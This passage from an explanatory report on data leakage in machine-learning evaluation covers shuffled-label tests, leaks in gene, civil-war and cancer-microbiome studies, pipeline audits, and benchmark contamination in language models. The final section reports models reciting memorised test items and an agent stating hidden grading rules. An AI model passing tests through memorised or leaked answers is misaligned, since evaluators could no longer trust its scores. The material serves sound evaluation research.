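| Leave-one-out, after choosing genes with all 20 samples | None in 90.2% of data sets |
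| Leave-one-out, choosing genes afresh each time without the test sample | Median of 11, with a range from 0 to 20 |

The middle row holds out a sample for testing, but only after the features have been chosen using all 20 labels, including that sample's. Among 6,000 random features, about six will differ between the classes by an amount that chance produces once in 1,000. Because the researcher picks those features using every label, they happen to agree with the test sample's label too, and removing that sample from the training set afterwards doesn't correct this.

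A shuffled-label test would expose this mistake if the researchers chose the genes again after every shuffle. The shuffled runs would then also show almost no errors, so the real result would not stand out. If the researchers instead chose the genes once, before shuffling, those genes would fit only the real labels. The shuffled runs would make about 10 errors and the real run none, so the flawed result would get the smallest possible p-value.

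Simon describes a published breast cancer study in which the faulty method gave an error rate of 27% for patients who stayed free of disease, compared with 41% for the correct method. The correct figure appeared only in the online supplement.

Choosing settings on the test data has a similar but milder effect. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 data sets of pure noise, each with 40 samples and 6,000 features. They picked the settings with the lowest cross-validated error and reported that error, as many researchers did. The reported error was below 30% in 38% of the data sets for a support vector machine and in 18.5% for another type of classifier. On new data, the classifiers did no better than chance. Nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings inside each training portion, removed most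 of the bias.

In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) used shuffled labels to measure how much a researcher gains by trying many methods. They took two real gene datasets, one with 22 normal and 40 cancerous colon tissues and one with 50 normal and 52 cancerous prostate tissues. They shuffled the labels 20 times, ran 124 variants of ten common classifiers on each shuffle, and kept the lowest error rate.

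| | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common class | 35% | 49% |
| Typical classifier on shuffled labels (median) | 43% | 52% |
| Best of 124 on shuffled labels (median) | 31% | 41% |
| Best classifier on the real labels | 11% | About 6% |

The 31% error on the colon data is only slightly below the 35% that results from ignoring the genes altogether. But compared with a typical classifier, picking the best one lowered the apparent error on shuffled labels by 11 or 12 percentage points. Much of this drop came from choosing among the ten basic methods, and tuning each one added only moderately to it. When the researchers discarded up to 40% of the samples, the lowest error on the real labels stayed about the same, because each classifier did worse on average but the best of the 124 benefited more from chance.

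Boulesteix and Strobl suggest reporting the best error rate on shuffled labels alongside the best on real labels, for example as a reduction from 31% to 11%. The company could do this for the 20 versions of its scorer. If their errors are unrelated, the best of 20 random guessers will score about 55% on 400 independent pairs, so the best real version should be compared with 55%. Every shuffle requires training all 20 versions again, so this takes little compute only if the versions are small.

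When a model has been chosen from several candidates, retraining only the winner on shuffled labels saves time but can produce more false alarms than repeating the whole search. Alve simulated this with 40 people and no real effect. With eight candidate models, retraining only the winner gave false alarms in 24% of simulated data sets, compared with 4% when the whole search was repeated. The exact rates are uncertain because the simulation covered only 25 to 30 data sets per setting, but the reason for the difference is clear. Repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled AUCs from 0.667 to 0.719, so an AUC between those values would look significant if only the winner were retrained, but not if the whole search were repeated.

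Repeating the search also raised the average shuffled AUC from 0.479 to 0.557, even though each choice used only training data. Alve warns that such a shift is not in itself a sign of bias, and did not rule out that it came from pooling the scores of different kinds of model. An average shuffled AUC away from 0.5 is a reason to investigate, though the cause will sometimes be harmless.

### Shuffling by person

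If a data set has many records per person, the way the labels are shuffled determines what the test can detect. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) examined how much a classifier gains from recognising people when a random split puts their records in both the training and test sets. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's records the same new diagnosis. The new diagnoses are unrelated to disease, but each person's diagnosis is the same in training and testing, so a classifier that recognises a person's voice from training can still predict their shuffled diagnosis correctly.

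They tried this on smartphone recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, who had each contributed at least 100. Over 1,000 shuffles, the null distribution was centred at an AUC of 0.95. The score with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of it, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's beyond who was speaking. On data from a finger-tapping task, also with 22 people, the null distribution was again well above 0.5, but the real score lay in its upper tail, so that classifier had also learned something about the disease. In both tasks, the null distribution moved towards 0.5 as the number of people grew, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

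Max Little objected that splitting by person makes models underfit. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find signs of underfitting, but underfitting cannot raise the score on shuffled diagnoses to 0.95. Much of the random split's advantage must have come from models recognising people.

Shuffling each record's label separately would have hidden the problem. One person's recordings would then carry conflicting diagnoses, so recognising the speaker would not help predict the shuffled labels. The null distribution would centre on 0.5, and the real score would look highly significant. As Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, a small p-value from that shuffle means the classifier recognises the disease or the people, but does not show which.

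In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) ran the test with both kinds of split. They recorded 1,600 movements of 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic children reaching for a bottle, and shuffled the diagnoses by child.

| Split | Accuracy with real diagnoses | Shuffled diagnoses | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| By movement | 100% | All above 50% | 0.17 |
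| By child | 75% | Around 50% | 0.01 |

The perfect score is the less convincing of the two. No run can beat 100%, so a p-value of 0.17 means that about one shuffled run in six was also perfect. The second row gives evidence that the movements do contain signs of autism, which the first row does not rule out. When recognising the children is enough for a nearly perfect score, a real difference between the groups can barely raise it.

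The honesty data have a similar problem if a judge ranked four answers to each prompt and a random split holds out one of the six pairs. The held-out label then follows from the other five whenever another answer ranks between the two, which is true of three of the six pairs. The scorer is at chance on the other three, so its average accuracy is 75%. This holds even if the rankings are random, so flipping all of a prompt's labels together would put the null at 75% and reveal the leak. Flipping each pair separately would no longer keep the six labels consistent with a ranking, and the null would drop to 50%. If the company splits by prompt, as it should, the null will be 50% with either method unless near-copies of a prompt are on both sides of the split.

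### Shuffling features within classes

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe the ordinary label shuffle and add a second test, which keeps the labels fixed and shuffles each feature's values separately among examples of the same class. This preserves each feature's relationship with the label but removes the relationships between features within a class. If a classifier does just as well on the shuffled data, it was not using combinations of features.

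Suppose a small model judges whether an answer is honest from two yes-or-no features, whether it sounds confident and whether its claims have support. Half of the answers are confident, half have support, and an answer counts as honest when the two features match. Neither feature alone predicts honesty. If each feature's values are shuffled separately within the honest and dishonest classes, confidence and support combine at random in both, and the model's accuracy falls to 50%. The same kind of shuffle would not lower the accuracy of a model that uses only answer length.

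The test needs data with separate features, which text doesn't have. The nearest equivalent for the honesty scorer is to keep each pair of answers with its label but replace its prompt with one from another pair. If accuracy is the same after retraining on this data, the scorer probably scores the answers without using the prompt. As with the baseline that isn't given the prompt, this doesn't necessarily mean it is using a shortcut.

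### Three ways to get a misleading result

Retraining a model takes a lot of computing time, so some software shuffles only the test labels and compares them with predictions the model has already made. Korkmaz (2026) studied this method in *bioLeak*, a paper on a software package for finding leakage, by simulating 9,000 data sets, some clean and some with leaks. The simulations took 75 minutes, but would have taken over 100 hours with retraining for every shuffle.

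Shuffling the labels without retraining had a false alarm rate of 6% to 10.5%, depending on the data, instead of 5%. Worse, it cannot distinguish a leak from a real relationship. Because the predictions stay fixed, they are unrelated to the shuffled labels, so the null distribution is always near chance. The p-value shows only whether the predictions are associated with the recorded labels, whatever the reason. When the simulated data contained a real relationship, 84% of the data sets without a leak still had a significant result.

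With no real relationship in the data, a significant result could come only from a leak or a false alarm. The faster method found three kinds of leak in 85% to 100% of such data sets with 100 samples: features giving the average outcome for a person, the average outcome for a laboratory batch, and the outcome itself with noise added. It detected the fourth kind, a measurement from the future, no more often than it raised false alarms. That was expected, because this measurement carried information about the outcome only when the data contained a real relationship. A team with real data doesn't know in advance that there is no relationship to find, so these detection rates don't apply to it. The package retrains the model by default.

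In Korkmaz's example with real data, one model predicted three-year survival in ovarian cancer with an AUC of 0.610 when tested on studies absent from its training data. Another model, which had an ordinary random split and three deliberately leaky features, including a noisy copy of the outcome, reached 0.810. Shuffling the labels gave AUCs near 0.5 for both models. Both had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles, so the p-value did not reveal the leakage.

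Reusing parts of the original set-up can also distort the null. Many teams use stratified folds, which give every test portion about the same share of each class. Alve at first kept the folds built with the real labels, and the average shuffled AUC was 0.471. After a shuffle, some of the old folds hold too many positive cases, which leaves too few in the matching training data, so the model tends to score cases in those folds too low. Rebuilding the folds after each shuffle raised the average to 0.499 in the paper's text, or 0.490 in its results table. The original error would have made real scores look slightly better than they were. It did not affect the conclusion about the wrist monitors, whose score of 0.928 was far above either null.

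A data set can also allow too few shuffles. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) tested classifiers that distinguish drug-resistant from ordinary *Staphylococcus aureus* by how the bacteria scatter laser light. There were hundreds of measurements but only five bacterial strains, two resistant and three not. Five strains can be divided into groups of two and three in only ten ways, so p could never fall below 0.1. One classifier reached 80% accuracy with p = 0.8, which means that eight of the ten groupings, counting the real one, were at least as easy to learn. The paper takes the high p-values as support for the conclusion that the measurements contain no sign of resistance. The results show that 80% accuracy is no evidence of such a sign, but with only five strains, p could not have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if a strong sign existed.

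They also demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, where they could control whether the groups really differed. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other, and shuffled which five digits belonged together. With nothing else to distinguish the groups, a small network still classified about 99% of the images correctly, because it could recognise each digit and memorize its group. The p-value was above 0.9. When they rotated one group by about 45 degrees, accuracy rose by little more than a percentage point, but the p-value fell to 0.008. A second type of network had a p-value of 0.34 with the same rotation, so the test can miss a real cue when memorizing the groups already works well.

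Wadduwage and colleagues sped up retraining by computing image features once with a pretrained network and retraining only a small classifier on top. On one task this cut computing time by about 95%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72% and the p-value changed from 0.61 to 0.31, so the faster procedure tested a different model. If the company retrains only the last layer of its honesty scorer on shuffled labels, it will likewise learn little about what the full scorer can memorize or exploit.

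### What shuffling reveals and what passes

The table shows whether each problem would push the shuffled-label scores above chance if the team shuffles the labels first and repeats all the remaining steps when it retrains.

| Problem | Shuffling against the final model's predictions | Retraining, with each record shuffled separately | Retraining, with labels shuffled by person or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
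| A bug copies the label into the input | No | Yes | Yes |
| The team chose features using the test labels | No | Yes | Yes |
| The team reports the best of many versions | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same person or prompt is on both sides of the split | No | No | Yes |
| A feature from an outside source encodes the answer | No | No | No |
| The real labels go with a shortcut | No | No | No |
| The test answers were in a language model's pretraining data | No | No | No |

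The shuffle test misses the last three problems because shuffling breaks every connection between the inputs and the labels, including the ones that shouldn't be there. Suppose a hospital data set includes a billing code that staff enter only after a diagnosis. With real labels, a model that reads the code is almost always right. After a shuffle, the code still matches the real diagnoses but not the labels, so it is useless. The null distribution is therefore centred on chance, the real score is close to perfect, and the p-value is as small as it can be. The test would reveal the leak only if the code changed with the shuffled labels. A team can recompute features it derived from the labels, such as the average outcome in each study, after every shuffle, but it cannot recompute a code that hospital staff entered. As Alve notes, a null centred on chance does not prove that the features contain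 no stand-ins for the label.

A scorer that goes only by length comfortably passes the shuffled-label test, because longer answers win more often under the real labels but not under the shuffled ones. If all the judges mistook long, confident falsehoods for the truth, a scorer that makes the same mistake will also pass. A language model tested on a contaminated benchmark passes because it memorized the true answers, which don't match the shuffled ones.

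The company can adapt the test to a shortcut it already suspects. Alve recommends shuffling only within blocks when the data have a known structure such as sites or families, and the same method works for length. Suppose each prompt has one pair of answers, and the longer answer wins in 65% of the noisy labels. The company records whether the longer or shorter answer won each pair, then shuffles those records among the pairs. The longer answer still wins 65% of the time, but the pairs where it loses are now random. A scorer trained on these labels can learn only to prefer length, so the null will be near 65%. If the real scorer gets 72% and every shuffled run stays below 68%, the real scorer has learned something besides length, which could be honesty or another shortcut. Shuffling diagnoses within each hospital would test the pneumonia network in the same way, and its null would be near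 the 0.861 that comes from ranking patients by hospital.

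## Finding leakage in a data pipeline

A shuffled-label test misses some leaks, such as a billing code that hospital staff enter after a diagnosis. To find these, someone has to check what information each step of the pipeline uses, from the raw records to the test score.

### Types of leakage

In their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 reviews of errors in research that used machine learning. The reviews covered 17 fields and found errors in 329 papers, and every review reported leakage. The 2023 journal version lowered the count to 294. A running list on the project's Princeton University website, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. The list has 16 papers for one radiology review, while the preprint counted 62, which may partly explain the drop from 329 to 294.

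These counts show that leakage is common, but they can't be used to estimate a rate because nobody drew a random sample of papers. Most reviewers also read the papers but not the code, so they probably missed some leaks. A paper on the list may still have reached a correct conclusion.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | All 15 papers in a review of research on family relations |
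| Preprocessing before the split | A team copies rare cases to balance the classes, then splits the data, so copies of one case land on both sides |
| Choosing features with the test data | Picking genes by using every sample's label, as in Simon's simulation |
| Duplicates | A toxicology data set with the same entries in training and test |
| A feature the model should not have | Predicting high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it |
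| Training on the future | Predicting a civil war after training on data from later years |
| Related examples on both sides | Tissue images from one patient in training and test, when the claim is about new patients |
| An unrepresentative test set | An autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

The last type stretches the usual meaning of leakage, since leaving out hard cases inflates the score without giving the model any extra information.

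### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan then checked one field themselves, civil war prediction. They found 12 recent papers that used a separate test set and shared their code and data. Only four had leaks, and they were the same four that claimed complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), did much better than logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a single weight.

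The largest drop was in a 2016 paper by David Muchlinski and colleagues. Over 95% of the values in its test set were missing, and 70 of its 90 features had no values there. The team used software to estimate the missing values, but ran it on the training and test sets together and included the outcome, war or peace, among its inputs. The software therefore used each test case's outcome to fill in that case's features.

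For example, the filled-in figures for agricultural exports fell within a narrow range in peaceful cases. A random forest could learn that range in training and use it to identify peaceful cases in the test set. Logistic regression couldn't, because its prediction can only rise or only fall as a feature increases. In a simulation of this mistake, the more values Kapoor and Narayanan deleted and filled in, the more accurate the random forest appeared, even though each deletion removed real information.

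Two later papers, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, reused Muchlinski's training data with the missing values already filled in. The fourth, by Kaufman and colleagues, used features that recorded the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress. The table shows the best model of each kind before and after correction.

| Paper | Measure | Complex model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
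| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.95 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 99.0% → 97.4% | 98.7% → 97.2% |

The complex models' advantage disappeared or shrank to almost nothing. In the last case, predicting that each country would stay at war or at peace, as in the previous year, was right 97.5% of the time. The corrected figures don't prove that complex models can never help. Results on a test set with 95% of its values missing, for instance, are weak evidence about forecasting with good data.

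### The cancer microbiome study

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020), Rob Knight of the University of California San Diego and his team looked for traces of microbes in 18,116 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of genetic data from cancer patients. They reported that most major cancers had their own microbial signature, in tumors and even in blood. Most of their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate.

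Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data because many classifiers relied on microbes that were implausible in humans, such as ocean species, and found two errors.

The first was that the team had counted human DNA as bacterial. It had taken the reads (short stretches of sequenced DNA or RNA) that did not match a human reference genome and compared them with a database of microbial genomes. Many human reads remained after this filtering, and some of the microbial genomes contained mislabelled human DNA. In bladder cancer samples, the average count for *Streptococcus* was 560,000 reads in the original data and 36 in the reanalysis.

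The second error arose in normalization, a step meant to remove technical differences between samples. For one virus, this step turned numbers with almost no information into a marker for a type of cancer.

1. The raw data count reads of *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp, in 17,625 samples. The count is two in one sample and zero in all the others, so it is useless for telling cancers apart.
2. Normalization first converts the counts to logarithms and adjusts for each sample's total number of reads. Zero has no logarithm, so the usual formula adds 0.5 to every count. A zero becomes log₂(0.5/1) = −1 in a sample with one million reads and log₂(0.5/4) = −3 in a sample with four million. The zeros are no longer equal.
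3. A second step estimates how values vary with technical conditions, such as the sequencing center, and adjusts for them. It adjusts the former zeros too, so their new values can depend on where and how a laboratory processed the sample.
4. After normalization, 71 of the 79 tumors of one type, adrenocortical carcinoma, had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other samples had a value that low.
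5. A classifier can now flag every sample at or below that value. This rule catches 90% of these cancers and wrongly flags about 0.4% of all samples. In one version of the data, the shrimp virus became the most important feature for recognising this cancer.

The second and third steps describe how this kind of normalization generally works. Gihawi and colleagues compared the data before and after normalization, but they do not know exactly where the original code went wrong.

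They also tested the effect on a larger scale. They kept only samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, which left 12,803 primary tumors and 66 microbes. They then replaced the zeros with their normalized values and ran the original team's code on the result. The classifiers had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of the 32 had AUCs at least as high as the published ones.

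### The authors' replies

The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the normalization software never received the cancer type. When they trained classifiers on data from one sequencing center at a time, raw and normalized data gave equivalent AUCs. They also found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their database and attributed the lower read counts to a newer human reference genome. Even with their critics' pipeline, they found differences between cancer types.

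Withholding the cancer type does not rule out a leak. If one center processed most samples of a particular cancer, correcting for the center could also mark that cancer. The team also reported that shuffling the labels lowered performance equally on raw and normalized data, but values that depend on the center would pass that test. The reply covers only the cancer type. *PTTM*, another study that used the same two steps, set the software to preserve differences between tumor and normal tissue. If Knight's team did this too, the software had the label that the team's tumor-versus-normal classifiers were supposed to predict.

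The comparison within centers is better evidence, because a classifier cannot use the center to predict the cancer. It suggests that the raw counts differ between cancers, but it does not show that microbes cause the difference, or that classifiers trained on all the centers together ignored the artificial values.

Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, argue that an empty feature can become informative without any leakage. (Korem also co-signed the team's reply.) A common transformation adds a tiny number, such as 0.000001, to every value, divides by the sample's geometric mean and takes the logarithm. In their simulation, the geometric mean was about 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other, so the empty feature became ln(0.000001/0.018) ≈ −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second. The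 transformation uses no labels and no other samples, so the feature legitimately summarizes the rest of the sample.

With this transformation, they reproduced three of the four suspicious patterns Gihawi and colleagues had described. They could not reproduce the fourth, a virus with zero reads in all 906 head and neck samples, and they acknowledge that they have not ruled out a leak. It also seems unlikely that summaries of 71 different samples would match to nine decimal places. Values determined by something the samples share, such as a sequencing center, could easily match.

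In *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, Coster, Margalit and colleagues (2026) checked a later data set on fungi in tumors, which had gone through the same normalization. The inflated read counts were largely fixed, but false signals remained. One fungus had no reads in 665 of 666 prostate samples, yet it was the third most important feature for telling tumor from normal tissue. This signal was much weaker than the one from the shrimp virus. The cutoff they give flags 55% of the tumors but, by their figures, also about 29% of the normal samples.

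*Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. The notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), says expert reviewers confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them were no longer supported. It does not say which error was decisive. Knight called the retraction warranted but said the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

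By then, other researchers had used the data in at least a dozen studies, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of their own, explaining in a *Retraction Note* that they could not reproduce their results with an updated pipeline. Some cancers may still have characteristic microbes. A 2026 re-evaluation, *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, found many reported links unreliable but identified some as trustworthy.

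### Auditing the features

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a sheet of 21 questions for finding leaks. They report that answering them would have revealed the leaks in all four civil-war papers, though they already knew what those leaks were. An audit can start with the features.

One way to find leakage is to list every feature, who or what records it, and when, then check whether its value would already exist at the moment of prediction. In the data used by Kaufman and colleagues, 17 features failed this test. Six recorded whether a war had begun, and three counted wars in progress. Four, such as the war's estimated duration, were blank unless a war had begun, so even a missing value revealed whether one had. The other four, including population and income per person, are reasonable predictors if measured a year earlier, but a war can change them within the year.

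For the honesty scorer, the company should list everything in the text that reaches the model. For example, if the labelling tool let judges correct typing errors in the answer they preferred, the model could identify the preferred answer by its clean spelling.

With a few dozen features, this takes an expert in the field a few hours. With hundreds, one argument can cover a whole group of features. Korkmaz's software can also scan for single features that predict the label suspiciously well. The scan is quick, but it can miss a leak spread across several features. The written list misses leaks in features whose contents don't match their descriptions.

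### Tracing the preprocessing

For every step that fills gaps, rescales values or corrects for batches, write down which examples it used and whether it had access to the labels. Anything the step estimates should come from the training set alone. Two reruns with fixed random seeds can check this:

1. Randomly change the held-out labels and rerun the preprocessing. No feature should change.
2. Delete the held-out examples and rerun it. The training features should stay the same.

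The first rerun would have exposed the leakage caused by filling in missing values in Muchlinski's paper. The second would flag a batch correction fitted to all the samples together, even if the correction never used the labels.

Tracing takes longer than listing features and requires the code and the raw data. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found the four civil-war errors by reading the papers. Tracing also misses leaks introduced before the team received the data. Colaresi and Mahmood could have handled every step correctly and still had the leak, because the file they reused already contained it. That file marked 777 rows as "peace" although the original data recorded no outcome for them.

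### Searching for duplicates

Comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each example's contents, can reveal exact copies on both sides of the split. A second search can then find near-copies, as when building the held-out set. Both searches need to use the final files, because balancing the classes or augmenting the data can create new copies after an earlier check.

Searching 10,000 preference pairs for exact matches takes minutes. The search will miss paraphrases and different photographs of the same object. If there are copies, you can score the model separately on test examples with and without a match in the training set. A large gap suggests that the copies inflated the score, although the matched examples may just be easier.

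### Removing the strongest feature

One way to find leakage is to remove the feature the model relies on most and retrain. In an example by Korkmaz, a model trained on mostly random measurements from 40 simulated people had an AUC of 0.54. Adding each person's average outcome as a feature raised it to 0.92, even though the data were correctly split by person. Retraining without that feature would reveal the leak, because the AUC would fall back to about 0.54.

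Each removal requires one training run. A sharp drop in performance shows that the feature matters but not that it is illegitimate, since removing an excellent blood test would have the same effect. Someone has to look at the feature and explain why it works, which would have been difficult to do for a feature based on a shrimp virus.

If the score barely drops, other features may contain the same leak, just as removing one of Kaufman's six records of a war's beginning would leave five. It is safer to remove suspicious features as a group, and then train a model on that group alone. The honesty scorer has no separate features, but the company can remove parts of the text, such as formatting, or correct the spelling in every answer.

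### Rebuilding the pipeline

Someone who did not write the original code can start again from the raw records, split them first, and fit every later step on the training set only. They can then train the same model on the rebuilt data and compare the two versions on the same test examples. This step usually takes the most work, but it measures the combined effect on the test score of all the leaks it removes.

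A rebuild misses errors that both versions share, such as wrong labels or a public database with human DNA labeled as bacterial. It can also change the score for reasons unrelated to leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan had to fill in missing values in Muchlinski's data with different software, because the original program could not handle features with no values in the test set. Some of the drop from 0.95 to 0.64 may come from that change.

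### Leaks that barely change the score

In Colaresi and Mahmood's data, fixing the leak lowered the best random forest's AUC by 0.16 but raised logistic regression's from 0.77 to 0.79. In Wang's data, two logistic regression models each gained 0.01 and a third lost 0.06. These results show that a leak can greatly inflate one model's score without raising another's. The small gains don't prove that the leak had lowered those models' scores, because the corrected runs also differed in other ways, such as which features they included.

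A small drop in accuracy can also change how models rank. Kaufman's best model lost only 1.6 percentage points, but it then did worse than the rule that repeats last year's outcome.

A leak that affects only the training data can lower the held-out score. Suppose the judges corrected typing errors in the winning answers of the training pairs, but the held-out pairs came from a tool without that option. The scorer could match nearly every training label by learning to pick the answer with cleaner spelling, but score close to 50% on the held-out pairs. Without the leak, it might have reached 70%. The company might wrongly conclude that the data were too noisy to teach honesty.

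The company should fix any leak it finds, even when the score stays the same, because a larger scorer trained on the same data may use a leak that the current one doesn't.

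## When a language model has already seen the test

The company builds its honesty scorer on a language model that another developer trained on a large part of the web. That text may have included the company's prompts, its answers or a public test it plans to use, a kind of leakage called contamination. An audit of the company's own pipeline can't show whether this happened. Splitting the data differently won't fix it, because the developer trained the model on the text before the company made any split.

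The original developer can't easily guarantee a clean test either. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that the Qwen family of language models trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, and that sites such as GitHub host benchmark problems alongside their official solutions. A developer can delete exact copies, but people also translate questions, reword them and quote them in forum posts. A test that was clean for one model can also be contaminated for its successor, because the next copy of the web may include it.

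### What each detection method can prove

The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model remembers it, and the search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can rarely run this search because most developers keep their training data private, though the data for the OLMo models are public. The other methods require access only to the model.

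Wu and colleagues gave models the first part of a test problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size. The problems came from MATH-500, an older set of 500 competition problems, and from a version of LiveMathBench released after both models.

| Share of the problem shown | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, LiveMathBench | Llama, LiveMathBench |
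|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65.8% | 17.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 54.6% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both models completed 5% of the new problems (top row), so some endings are easy to guess. But guessing can't explain completing the last 60% of a competition problem word for word 39% of the time. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A low completion rate proves less than a high one, because a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

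Another method is to write replicas, which are new questions meant to match the old ones in kind and difficulty. If accuracy drops on the replicas, the old score overstated what the model can do on new questions, unless the replicas are harder. If a model that cannot have seen the original questions scores the same on both sets, difficulty is a poor explanation for the drop.

Editing existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, repeated a study called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the edited ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. These drops suggest that some of the skill was specific to the familiar versions. They don't prove that the originals were in the training data, since a developer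 can tune a model towards a benchmark by training it on similar tasks. If the edits made the tasks harder, that would also lower both models' scores by similar amounts.

An agent's reasoning can reveal more than its score about whether it has seen a test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades agents with hidden tests, and Qin and colleagues looked for cases where an agent stated grading rules that were not in its instructions. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges, so the model could have guessed these, but guessing is a less convincing explanation for the overall count. Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed at least one apparent hidden rule in 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor did so in six. An automatic judge did the counting, so some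 of these may be mistakes. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker had earlier edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule.

### Letting a model run on

Qin and colleagues' main experiment avoids the weakness of the completion test, which always shows the model part of the text it has to produce. They used base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants, and which continue whatever text they are given. The researchers gave the model a few solved examples and one test question, and switched off the signals that normally make it stop after answering. The model then wrote more questions and answers in the same format. If it reproduced other questions from the test set, it had almost certainly learned them in training, because no part of them was in the input.

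A test item counted as leaked only if one generated item contained the complete question, all of its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. The matching ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, but paraphrases did not count. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count either.

The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling "examble". On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one run produced 15 further items, 14 of which completely matched the originals. The table gives the share of items leaked on four of the benchmarks, and each model's average score over all 20 before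 and after the researchers gave leaked items zero credit. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Average score | Average with zero credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
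| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

Zero credit moved ERNIE from first place to last.

Even a strict rule can produce false positives. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence of a pair can work out the other, so Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage. A model with a result of 0% recited no items in this experiment, but it may still have trained on them.

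### Why zero credit may overcorrect

Giving leaked items zero credit assumes that the model would have got them all wrong if it had never seen them, which is implausible for a capable model. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.21% to 17.21% under this rule, yet DeepSeek's base model, for which almost none of GSM8K had leaked, scored 84.15%.

HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval but runs more tests on the code. When leaked items get zero credit, ERNIE scores 3.66% on HumanEval and 78.66% on HumanEval+, so at least one of these is a bad estimate of its programming ability. The scores differ because an item counts as leaked only if ERNIE reproduces its reference solution. HumanEval+ can have different reference solutions, which ERNIE seldom reproduced, so only 6.1% of its items counted as leaked, even though ERNIE recited the questions for 98.8% of them. Zero credit therefore probably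 understates ERNIE's ability on HumanEval and overstates it on HumanEval+.

A second estimate, worked out from the published figures, uses only the items that did not leak. On GSM8K, 19.9% of the items did not leak, and ERNIE's correct answers to them made up 17.21% of the whole test, so it got 17.21/19.9 = 86% of them right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. The gap is much larger on GPQA, where it got 50% of the unleaked items right and 76% of the leaked ones. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on GPQA as a whole, so ERNIE's lead on that test seems to come from questions it had seen, but most of its GSM8K score probably does not.

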